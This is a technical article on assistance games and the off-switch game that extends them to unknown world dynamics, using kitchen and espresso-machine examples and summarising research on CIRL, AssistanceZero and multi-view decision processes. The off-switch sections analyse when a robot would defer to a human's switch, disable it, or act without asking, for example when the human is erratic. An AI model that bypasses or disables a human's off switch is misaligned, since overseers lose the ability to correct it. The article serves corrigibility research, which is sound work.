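# Assistance games and off-switch analyses when the dynamics of the world are unknown

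## Assistance games, the off-switch game and what both take as known

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. The machine and the person share the same score, but only the person can see the scoring rule, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does. The off-switch game is a much smaller, single-round model built on the same idea. Researchers use it to study when such a machine would let a person turn it off. Both models belong to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

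In both models, only the person's goal is uncertain. The machine and the person both already know what the machine's actions will do to the world. A real household robot would often lack that knowledge, and people are often wrong about their own appliances. How much of the models' reassuring behaviour remains without this knowledge depends on exactly where the models use it, which takes some definitions to explain.

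### States, actions and beliefs in a kitchen

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a running example in which a human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At each step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both score 1 if they make the meal the human wants and 0 otherwise. The human cannot tell the robot which meal that is, an assumption that represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

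The *state* is the amount of each ingredient on the counter. An *action* is a choice of ingredient. The *transition dynamics*, written T, give the probability of each next state given the current state and actions. In this kitchen T is trivial, because preparing a unit of an ingredient always adds one unit to the counter, but a fuller version would include the chance that the toaster burns the bread. The *reward* is the score, which depends on a *reward parameter* θ, here the meal the human wants. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

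A Markov decision process describes a single decision-maker's problem in terms of states, actions, transition dynamics and a reward. If part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the decision-maker has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden part.

The robot in the kitchen cannot observe θ. Suppose it starts with even odds on the sandwich and the soup, and the human reaches for bread. If the robot assumes that the human picks ingredients in proportion to the recipe, bread has probability 2/3 under the sandwich and 1/4 under the soup, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the sandwich from 1/2 to 8/11 (about 0.73). Tomatoes would have identified the recipe with certainty. The proportions are only an illustration, but the robot needs some such rule linking wants to actions, called a *behavioural model*,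 before it can learn anything from an action.

### The definition of the game, and why a belief about θ is enough

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its best-known form, usually shortened to CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique that infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Used naively, it produces a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning and then tries to get coffee for itself. The CIRL robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

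Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S, the set of world states;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which depends on the parameter;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the distribution from which chance draws the starting state and the reward parameter;
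- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, s₀ and θ are drawn from a distribution P₀ that the human and the robot both know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action, then see each other's action, and T determines the next state. Both receive the same reward, but the robot cannot infer θ from its rewards, because its policy can depend only on the history of states and actions. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

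Sharing a reward with the robot gives the human a reason to teach it. In the paper's office-supplies example, the human makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind, and θ is the weight the human puts on paperclips. If θ = 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's choice yields 0.02 less at first, but the robot's yields 4.1 more. Making one of each gives a higher total than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. By symmetry, it gives a higher total than making two paperclips when θ < 51/92. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

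Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Algorithms for the general case, the decentralized POMDP, take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the human's private information is a single item, θ, which is fixed from the start. The game can be recast as a problem for one decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see and so does not know θ. The coordinator gives the robot a plain action and the human a rule ("if you want a sandwich, take bread; if you want soup, take tomatoes"). The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the resulting action. The coordinator has to keep track of the pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, in which the coordinator can match the return of any pair of policies in the game.

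It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In the kitchen, if each ingredient's count runs from zero to "three or more", there are 64 world states and 128 hidden states. The only parts of the history these policies need are what is on the counter and one number, the probability the robot assigns to a sandwich.

The reduced problem can still be large, because the coordinator chooses among rules. There are |A^H|^|Θ|·|A^R| combinations of a rule for the human and an action for the robot, which comes to 64 in the kitchen with two recipes and over four million with ten. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential term by computing the human's best response directly during planning, which leaves only the robot's four actions to search. The optimal pair also assumes that the human and robot coordinate perfectly before the human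 sees θ, a limit that better algorithms do not remove. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that two real players would first have to arrive at such an understanding.

### The coffee lesson

T is given in the tuple, just as the list of actions is. The coordinator uses T at every step to predict what will happen next, and the hidden state includes θ but not T.

The introduction to the CIRL paper contains an example that fits poorly with this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to get coffee. The human would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and show it what to do if the pot has been on the heating plate too long. The robot could also ask questions, for instance about a button marked with a puff of steam, and practise making a pot while the human guides it. This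 is a convincing argument for teaching over mere demonstration, but most of the lesson has nothing to do with θ. What the steam button does and what happens to coffee left on the heat are facts about T, although how much anyone minds the result is a matter of reward. The location of the supplies is part of the state, which both players see. In the game as defined, the robot knows all this from the start, so asking about the button would waste a move. The example does not mention how strong the human likes her coffee, though her preferences are the one thing a CIRL robot doesn't know.

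The omission was a defensible modelling choice. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game, a minimal extension of the Markov decision process to two players, one of whom does not know the objective. He added that the game people face with AI systems has many humans, changing rewards and much partial information.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption that the dynamics are known. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled assistance games up to house-building in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goal structures. The assistant plans by simulating sequences of moves. It doesn't know the goal or the human's next move, so a neural network learns to predict both. It then calculates the next state from its own move and the human's. With a simulated human, the assistant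 built 27% of the goal structure and cut the human's own building actions from about 200 to 158. Sixteen human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. Assuming known dynamics is fairly realistic in a world of blocks that stay where someone puts them, but it would be much less realistic in a kitchen.

Two theoretical papers from July 2026 also do not address unknown dynamics. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly and efficiently, but they include the transition rule in the game's definition as a given, as the original formulation did. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove the first efficiency guarantees for learning to play assistance games over many rounds, but their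 model has no transitions. In each round the human sees a new θ, the two players act in turn, and the reward depends only on their two actions and θ, with no world state carried over to the next round.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game has no transitions either. A robot with a fixed objective cannot achieve it once the robot is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) designed the game to examine whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

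The robot is considering some action a, which is worth U_a to the human. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer, which means that it announces the action and waits while the human decides whether to allow it or to press the switch. The payoffs, which human and robot share, are these:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would allow the action |
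|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U_a |
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U_a. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. Write π(U_a) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U_a. The deference incentive Δ is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U_a)·U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

A rational human allows the action when U_a ≥ 0 and presses the switch when U_a < 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U_a > 0 and some to U_a < 0. Compared with acting at once, deferring changes the outcome only when the action is harmful and the human blocks it, so the gain is E[−U_a | U_a < 0]·Pr(U_a < 0). Compared with switching off, deferring changes the outcome only when the action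 is good and the human allows it, so the gain is E[U_a | U_a > 0]·Pr(U_a > 0). Δ is the smaller of these two gains, and neither can be negative.

Suppose the robot can clear out the bottom shelf of the fridge. It assigns a 70% chance to this being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers, a rational human lets it proceed in the good case and switches it off in the bad one, which gives an expected value of 7, so Δ is 7 − 1 = 6.

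This follows from a standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. By choosing, the human in effect tells the robot the sign of U_a before anything irreversible happens. Confidence weakens the robot's incentive to defer but doesn't reverse it. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, Δ is about 0.40 when the mean is 0 and about 0.08 when the mean is 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain. A switch that works at random does destroy the incentive. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability p whatever its value, deferring has expected value p·E[U_a], which is never more than the larger of E[U_a] and 0.

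All of this rests on U_a, and U_a packs a great deal into one number. In the terms of the larger game one could write it as

U_a = Σ T(s′ | s, a)·V(s′; θ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V is what each is worth to a human with reward parameter θ. Clearing the shelf might be worth −20 because the human treasures the leftovers, or because the shelf is cracked and will give way. The first reason lies in θ and the second in T. The off-switch game does not distinguish them, and for the theorem they need no distinguishing, so long as the human knows the total. But she can know the total only if she knows what the action would do, crack included. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues grant in a footnote that human and robot may have different information about the world, though the model itself makes no use of the point. Nor does anyone learn over repeated rounds, which sets the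 game apart from the question of safe interruptibility, whether a learning agent that people keep interrupting still comes to behave as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

### Four assumptions inside "known dynamics"

"Known dynamics" combines four assumptions, and a household with a new espresso machine could violate any of them. If only the human has read the manual, the robot does not know T. If only the robot has read it, the human does not know T. If both have read it but neither is aware that the other has, each knows T without knowing that the other does. Even when both know T and know that the other does, the robot may still not know how this human chooses actions based on what they want and know.

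The robot uses its knowledge of T both to plan and to infer what the human wants from her actions. For example, it can treat her pressing the steam button as evidence that she wants frothed milk only if it knows that the button makes froth.

The assumption that the human knows T is easier to miss, because it appears in the algorithms and is not listed separately in the CIRL tuple. Malik and colleagues compute how much the human values each of her actions by averaging over next states with the same T that governs the real world, and then have her choose based on those values. The modelled human therefore plans with the true dynamics. They also allow for a "Boltzmann-rational" human, who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. She sometimes chooses badly, but her errors are random and her estimates of the actions' values are still correct. Someone who firmly but wrongly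 believes that the steam button starts the brewing will instead repeat the same mistake every morning. The corresponding assumption in the off-switch game is that the human knows U_a.

Mutual knowledge matters because much of the play is communication. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that, since both players know P₀, either can compute the robot's belief after any human action, given the human's policy, so the human can choose an action for what it will convey. T must be mutually known for the same reason. If the robot suspects that the human has never read the manual, it will attribute her pressing the steam button to confusion, and if she thinks the robot suspects this, she will not bother with the signal. In a LessWrong retrospective, *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher describes extending CIRL to a human who is still learning her own tastes.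 The robot must then hold a distribution over the human's distribution over θ, which is a far larger object than a distribution over θ. The project gave up on tracking it explicitly and trained a neural network to act well without doing so. A robot would presumably face a similar problem with a human who is unsure of the dynamics.

The fourth assumption, that the robot knows how the human decides, becomes an assumption about dynamics once the robot plans. To predict what follows its action, the robot must predict both the human's move and the next state. Malik and colleagues write the probability of that pair as T multiplied by the probability that the human chooses that move. An error in the second factor makes the robot's predictions wrong, just as an error in T would. Their method allows for an irrational human only if the robot knows the distribution her actions come from.

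Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which this factor alone is wrong. A human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. At a certain point, the first shape can use only a block at the side, while the second can use a block at the side or on top. If the robot assumes the human builds as if she were alone, seeing her place a block at the side raises its belief in the first shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 0.30, for example, rises to at most 0.46, which is still below one half. If the human wants the first shape and the robot's belief in it starts below one third, the robot will finish the wrong shape whatever she does, even though it knows the physics completely. A robot that expects her to choose moves for what they reveal can raise its belief above this limit.

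Evidence from real players also supports this. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build in Minecraft. The two that assumed people simply maximize reward predicted real players' actions far worse than the models that drew on recordings of human play, and training with those two produced the worst-performing assistants.

In the off-switch game, the behavioural model alone can determine the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. For less extreme cases, they model the human as allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. In the fridge example, Δ is 6 when β is close to 0, about 1.7 at β = 20 and about −0.03 at β = 100, where the robot clears the shelf without asking.

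## Assistance games in which the dynamics are unknown

Suppose the kitchen gets an espresso machine with two unmarked buttons. One froths milk and the other brews black coffee. A *dynamics parameter* φ records which button does which, and the transition dynamics T become T_φ(s′ | s, a^H, a^R). An assistance game with unknown dynamics is then the tuple

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, {Φ, T_φ}, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

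where Φ is the set of possible dynamics parameters and P₀(s₀, θ, φ) is a joint prior over the starting state, the reward parameter and the dynamics parameter. Chance draws θ and φ once, and neither changes afterwards. If Φ has only one member, this is ordinary CIRL.

The tuple does not specify who observes φ. As in any assistance game, the human observes θ and the robot does not, but there is no equally natural choice for φ. It may be that neither player observes φ, or that only one does. The players may also start with different priors over φ, in which case no single P₀ can represent both.

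### Why an unknown machine is worth testing

We start with a robot that is alone in the kitchen and knows what coffee is worth, but not whether the machine works. The standard treatment, which *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes, makes the unknown dynamics φ a hidden part of the state. The robot then faces a larger problem, a POMDP whose rules it knows completely. This is called a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, a formulation for which *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites Martin (1967) and Duff (2002).

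The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for its value. With φ as the unknown parameter and b as the robot's belief about it, the equation reads

V(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′, P(s′ | s, b, a) is the average of T_φ(s′ | s, a) over the belief b, and b′ is the belief after the robot has seen s′. An action changes the robot's belief as well as the kitchen, and V counts both effects.

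Suppose instant coffee from the kettle is worth 6 every morning. The machine is equally likely to make coffee worth 10 every time or to ruin every cup, which is worth 0. Pressing the button once has an expected value of 5, so a robot with a single morning left should use the kettle. With a discount factor of 0.9, using the kettle forever is worth 60. Pressing the button once and then using the better method is worth 100 if the machine works and 54 if it doesn't, which averages 77. Testing the machine is better than always using the kettle for any discount factor above 1/3.

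A robot that replaced T_φ with its average would never find this out. It would treat every press as an independent coin toss worth 5 on average and always use the kettle. Averaging θ is harmless in one important case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot acts alone after a period of teaching, and so learns nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximize reward for the average θ under its belief. Averaging the dynamics causes errors even without further learning. If the machine works either always or never, with even odds, the chance of two good cups in a row is 1/2, but the averaged dynamics give 1/4.

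In the usual version, φ is the whole table of transition probabilities, and the belief is a table of counts. Each observed outcome adds one to a count. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, solving the equation exactly is intractable, so learning algorithms approximate it.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a further extension, in which the agent is also unsure how its observations depend on the hidden state. In an assistance game, the robot's main observation of θ is what the human does, so a robot that is unsure of its behavioural model is much like an agent with an unreliable sensor of unknown type. In the rest of this section, the robot knows the behavioural model, except for the parts that depend on what the human knows about φ.

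### Updating on an action and its result

With a human in the kitchen, each step gives the robot two pieces of evidence, her action and the change in the state. Its belief about the pair (θ, φ) changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ, φ, b) · T_φ(s′ | s, a^H, a^R)

The middle factor is the probability that a human with these wants and this knowledge takes the action she took. The last factor is the probability of the result, which depends only on φ because the machine works the same way whatever anyone wants. Her action always depends on θ, but it depends on φ only if she knows something about φ that the robot doesn't.

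If she knows no more about φ than the robot does, φ drops out of the middle factor. A belief that starts as a product b(θ)·b(φ) then remains a product, so the robot can update its beliefs about θ and φ separately, learning about her tastes from her choices and about the machine from its output. If she knows φ, a single action of hers can make the robot's beliefs about θ and φ dependent on each other.

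Take the two-button machine, with even odds on whether the human wants frothed milk or black coffee and even odds on which button is which. She knows the machine and presses the correct button nine times in ten. She presses the left one. Before anything comes out, the robot's belief is this:

| | Left button froths | Right button froths |
|---|---|---|
| She wants frothed milk | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| She wants black coffee | 0.05 | 0.45 |

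The robot still gives even odds that she wants frothed milk, and it is no surer what the buttons do. But it now knows that learning either fact would nearly settle the other. When the milk froths, the probability that she wanted frothed milk rises to 0.9. If the robot had left the room before the milk frothed, it could later have read in the manual what the buttons do and inferred how she probably takes her coffee.

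If she had never seen the machine before and had pressed a button at random, the robot would have learned only about the buttons from the same press and froth. So the robot has to know whether she is informed before it can interpret anything she does. When it doesn't know what she believes, either her wants or her beliefs can often explain the same behaviour equally well.

θ and φ can also be correlated in the prior, before anyone acts. A person who bought a coffee machine with a milk frother probably likes frothed milk, so discovering that her machine has a frother is evidence about her taste.

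### The common-information argument with φ included

The coordinator in the CIRL proof comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses one for teams in which any member may have private information, so the coordinator gives every member a rule. In a small example from the paper, two controllers each see one common bit and one private bit, and each picks one of two actions, which gives 256 pairs of strategies to compare. A coordinator that sees the common bit can treat its two values separately, with 16 pairs of rules for each, so it needs to compare only 32 pairs.

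The following derivation starts from their result and applies their argument to the extended game. Neither they nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state it as a theorem.

1. Put φ into the hidden state, which becomes (s, θ, φ). Nayyar and colleagues assume that the rule for the next state is given, and now it is: θ and φ stay as they are, and chance draws s′ from T_φ.
2. List each player's private information. If both players see every state and action, the only private items are those that chance showed to one player at the start.
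3. Let the coordinator choose a rule for each player based on those items.
4. Check that the probabilities of the next hidden state and the next shared observation depend only on the present hidden state and the chosen rules. They do, and so does the expected reward, so the coordinator faces a POMDP.
5. Translate back. Both players can work out the coordinator's rules from what they have both seen, so they can carry out any plan of the coordinator's, with the same expected value.

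The argument works whenever the players share a prior, whoever knows φ. The hidden state has |S|·|Θ|·|Φ| values in every case. The cases differ in the rules. In the kitchen with two recipes, 64 world states and four possible actions each, let φ record whether the toaster is sound or ruins half the bread. That gives 256 hidden states and the following rules:

| Who knows φ | Human's rule depends on | Robot's rule depends on | Combinations | Do θ and φ stay independent? |
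|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | recipe | nothing private | 64 | yes |
| Only the human | recipe and toaster | nothing private | 1,024 | no |
| Only the robot | recipe | toaster | 256 | yes |

The last column assumes that the prior treats θ and φ as independent.

Step 2 is the most likely to fail. If the human experiments with the machine while the robot is out, her private information becomes a growing record of what she tried and what happened, and the coordinator's hidden state has to include that record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in a general game of this type the hidden state contains each player's whole history of observations, which CIRL avoids. A reduction still exists, but it may be far too large to use. Unknown dynamics make this problem more likely, because in CIRL everyone already knows T, so the human would learn nothing from an hour alone with the machine.

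### Who has reason to teach whom

**Neither player knows φ.** The human has the same reason to teach θ as in CIRL. Neither player can teach φ, but either can experiment, and both learn from the test because both see the result. They will not value the test equally, because its value depends on θ, which only the human knows. Suppose testing the frother wastes milk worth 1, and knowing how it works is worth 4 if the human likes frothed milk and nothing if she doesn't. The robot should run the test only if it thinks the probability that she likes frothed milk is above 1/4. It may therefore be better for the robot to learn about her preferences before it tests the frother. If she chooses to test the frother before doing anything else, that is evidence that she likes frothed milk.

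The efficient algorithm of Malik and colleagues needs changes to work in this setting. It can compute the human's best response directly only because she sees the whole hidden state. A human who doesn't know φ acts on her belief about it, so the planner has to average over that belief before it can predict her actions.

**Only the human knows φ.** This game is the closest to CIRL. The human's private information is still one fixed item, now the pair (θ, φ). There are optimal policies that depend only on the state and the robot's belief about the pair, except that the human's policy also depends on the pair itself. She again sees the whole hidden state, so the shortcut of Malik and colleagues applies and reduces the 1,024 combinations in the table to the robot's four actions.

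The coffee lesson in the CIRL paper seems to describe this game too. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) says that the human's incentive to behave informatively makes CIRL "cooperative". Here that incentive extends to φ. She might press a button she has no use for, just to show the robot what it does. Because her actions carry information about both θ and φ, she also has reason to choose actions whose results will resolve the ambiguity between them, such as pressing the button while the robot is watching the cup.

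A robot that only watches an expert is in the same position, except that the expert isn't teaching it. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, report that the designers of two earlier methods of reward inference suggested handling unknown dynamics by adding a prior over them. The prior is easy to write down, but using it means working with every combination of reward and environment that could have produced the behaviour. Tossou and Dimitrakakis instead chose not to estimate the dynamics.

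**Only the robot knows φ.** Each player can now teach the other something, the human about θ and the robot about φ. The human's rule depends on θ and the robot's on φ, and the past is summarized by the coordinator's belief about both θ and φ instead of the robot's belief about θ. Under the coordinator's belief, θ and φ stay independent because the human's actions carry information only about θ and the robot's only about φ.

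Teaching the human φ helps the robot learn θ, so the robot has a reason to teach even if it could operate the machine well by itself. A human who doesn't know which button froths milk presses one at random, and the robot learns nothing about her taste. If the robot first shows her the frother, which uses up a jug of milk, it can learn about her taste from her next press. With the error rate used above, the chance that the robot's next cup is the one she wants rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

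Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a related effect with known dynamics. Their robot doesn't know where in a maze the human wants to go, but it can unlock doors. In each episode it commits to a policy that the human sees before she moves, so it effectively chooses the maze she will walk through. They show that the robot can learn the reward efficiently when its policies have a large effect on the transitions, since the human takes a different and informative route through each new maze. They assume that both players know the transition function. If the human did not know which doors were open, her route would depend both on where she wanted to go and on where she expected to find a way through. A robot that changed the maze without telling her would therefore learn much less from her route.

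### When the players start from different priors

In all three games above, the human and the robot share one prior, P₀. Nayyar and colleagues' coordinator uses it to form a belief from the shared history and to compute expected values. If the human and the robot hold different priors, and neither treats the other's opinion as evidence, the coordinator has no single prior to start from.

Return to the machine that makes coffee worth 10 or ruins every cup, with the kettle worth 6. The human is 90% sure that the machine works, and the robot gives it 40%. For a single cup she expects 9 from the machine and the robot expects 4, so she prefers the machine and the robot prefers the kettle. They don't disagree about what any cup of coffee is worth. In general, if V_φ(π) is the value of a joint policy π when the dynamics are T_φ, each player i ranks policies by

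J_i(π) = Σ p_i(φ) · V_φ(π),

where the sum runs over φ and p_i is that player's prior. The values V_φ(π) are common to both players and the weights are not, so the policy that maximizes J_H need not maximize J_R. "The best joint policy" then has no definite meaning. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) makes the underlying point about teams in general, that players need shared beliefs about the environment before they can put joint policies in order.

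One compromise is to maximize λJ_H + (1 − λ)J_R for some weight λ between 0 and 1. Because the rewards are shared, this is the same as planning with the blended prior λp_H + (1 − λ)p_R, and the reduction to a POMDP works again. Observations shift weight toward the prior that predicted them better. If the weights start equal and the machine makes a good cup, the weight on the human's prior rises to about 0.69. But nothing in the game determines λ, and the best plan depends on it. For a single cup, the blended plan uses the machine if λ is above 0.4 and the kettle if it is below. A real human would also have to follow a plan based on probabilities she doesn't believe.

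Control theorists encountered this problem long before assistance games existed. In *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, Basar (1985) sought an equilibrium instead of a best joint policy. In this equilibrium, each decision-maker responds well to the other under its own model. He gave conditions under which such an equilibrium exists and is unique for a class of two-person problems with quadratic objectives. *Recursive algorithms for optimal solutions of stochastic teams* also notes that the available theory of teams and games doesn't apply when agents build incompatible models.

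In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) study the setting closest to an assistance game in this literature. The human and robot both know the reward, which removes θ from the problem, but each has its own model of the transition dynamics. They prove that any two-player game with states and transitions, including one in which the players' interests conflict, can be rewritten in this form. For a single-round game, the construction adds a state for every possible payoff and has each player believe that a given pair of moves leads to the state carrying that player's own payoff. Disagreement about the dynamics can therefore be as bad as disagreement about goals, even when the players share a reward.

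Dimitrakakis and colleagues then suppose that the robot's model of the dynamics is correct and that the robot commits to a policy in advance. The human sees this policy and responds with the one that is best under her own model. The robot can plan in this game, but it has to keep track of the rest of its commitment as well as the current state, because what the human does now depends on what she expects the robot to do later. The best policy may depend on which states the players have already visited, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

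A robot that ignores the disagreement and plans as though the human had the true dynamics loses at most 2d/(1 − γ)² compared with the best joint policy, where d is the largest total difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, this bound is 800d. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 20, so the bound is informative only when d is below 0.025.

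The simulations suggest that the loss can be serious. In one, a human and a robot share control of a car, and the human, who overestimates the risk of an accident, wants to drive in a slower lane than is best. She can override the robot, but each override carries a penalty. Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that a robot that knew about her mistake did considerably better than one that assumed she was right about the risks. When the penalty was small, the second robot did worse than if both players had acted on her mistaken dynamics, because it kept choosing lanes she disliked and she kept overriding it. The simulation makes the convenient assumption that the human is shown the robot's policy and always responds optimally to it. In an earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) report that the robot can help even when its beliefs about her model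 are inaccurate.

The human in these experiments also never updates her estimate of the risk, however many journeys are safe, so the robot can work around her mistake but cannot correct it. If she instead had a prior over φ that gave the truth some probability, evidence that both players see would tend to bring their beliefs together. But someone has to produce that evidence, and the more pessimistic player may refuse.

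In the coffee example, the robot would not refuse for long. It expects the first press to be worth 2 less than using the kettle, but the press will show both players which method is better. The robot estimates that each later morning will then be worth 7.6 instead of 6, so without discounting, two more mornings are enough to make up the loss. If three mornings remain, the human and the robot both want to press the button, even though she is nearly certain the result will prove her right and the robot thinks it will probably prove her wrong.

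## Algorithms that learn the dynamics while assisting

The coffee examples so far had only a few possibilities, and both players could work out every consequence exactly. A robot in a real kitchen needs a procedure that runs on data. The most direct one repeats four steps:

1. Record the state, both players' actions and the next state, and update the estimate of the transition dynamics T.
2. For every candidate reward parameter θ, use the estimated T to calculate how good each of the human's available actions would have been for her.
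3. Use the behavioural model to turn those values into probabilities for the actions she took, and update the belief about θ.
4. Plan with the updated beliefs, and act.

Suppose the human knows her espresso machine well and uses it every morning. A good cup is worth 10 to her and a ruined one nothing, and the robot wants to learn v, the value she places on instant coffee from the kettle. If the machine works with probability p, her choice shows that v is below 10p. After seeing four cups, one of them good, the robot estimates p at 1/4 and concludes that v is below 2.5. After 40 cups, 28 of them good, its estimate of p is 0.7, and the same choices now show only that v is below 7. So the robot has to record her actions and reinterpret them whenever its estimate of T changes. Each time, it has to solve a planning problem for every candidate θ, which quickly requires a lot of computation. (A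 full Bayes-adaptive treatment would do this for every candidate T as well.) Researchers have mostly avoided this computation, either by giving the robot T or by using methods that don't need it.

### Learning about the person when the rules are known

Two years before CIRL, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. A human picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and takes turns with a robot that sees everything except the goal. The definition includes the transition function T and the human's policy, which need not be good and does not depend on the robot's beliefs.

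In practice the robot starts without knowing the person's policy or how often she has each goal, so Fern and colleagues have it estimate both. To make the robot useful early on, they give it a prior that favours policies close to optimal. This prior depends on the dynamics T, because which policies are close to optimal depends on T. A robot with the wrong T would therefore expect her to act in ways that suit the wrong dynamics.

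Assistance can be computationally hard even when T is known. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robot can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when T is deterministic. For POMDPs in general, the same problem is NP-complete when the dynamics are deterministic, which most computer scientists believe is easier. Assistance remains hard because the human can still act randomly. In the proof, her secret goal is one clause of a logical formula, and she sets some of the variables at random while the robot sets the others. The robot can be certain of success only if the formula is true, and deciding that is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological because the robot can learn practically nothing about her goal from her actions until it is too late to help.

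They therefore also study a restricted model in which the human is competent alone, accepts any help that suits her goal, and is never harmed by help that doesn't. Each accepted suggestion earns a bonus of 1. In this model, a robot that considers only the current step has an expected loss, compared with one that knows the goal, of at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With 16 equally likely folders, the entropy is 4 bits, so the robot misses at most four bonuses on average. Assistants built on the broader framework substantially reduced the user's effort in two game-like environments with human participants and in a folder-navigation task.

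The condition that help never does harm would be difficult to guarantee if the dynamics were unknown. Whether pressing the steam button can hurt anyone depends on T, so a robot that hasn't learned what the button does can't be sure that pressing it is safe.

AssistanceZero, the house-building system described earlier, also learns about the person and is given the world's dynamics, but it works at a much larger scale. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, and a player has over 20,000 possible actions. Correctly placing or removing a block scores +1, and doing so incorrectly scores −1. The simulated human was based on 18 recorded building sessions with five people, and its best version combined imitation of those recordings with planning.

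Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from reward. The PPO assistant built none of the goal structure, and after several modifications it built about 7%, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. They attribute this to the shared reward, which also depends on what the human does and is therefore a very noisy signal of how good the assistant's own move was. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place hardly any. AssistanceZero instead separates prediction from the choice of action. A version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, which is expected if the evidence about the goal is spread over the whole session.

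Laidlaw and colleagues also pretrained an assistant to predict a builder's moves, then trained it to imitate an expert human helper. The better simulated human needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with this assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The human participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and AssistanceZero 3.1.

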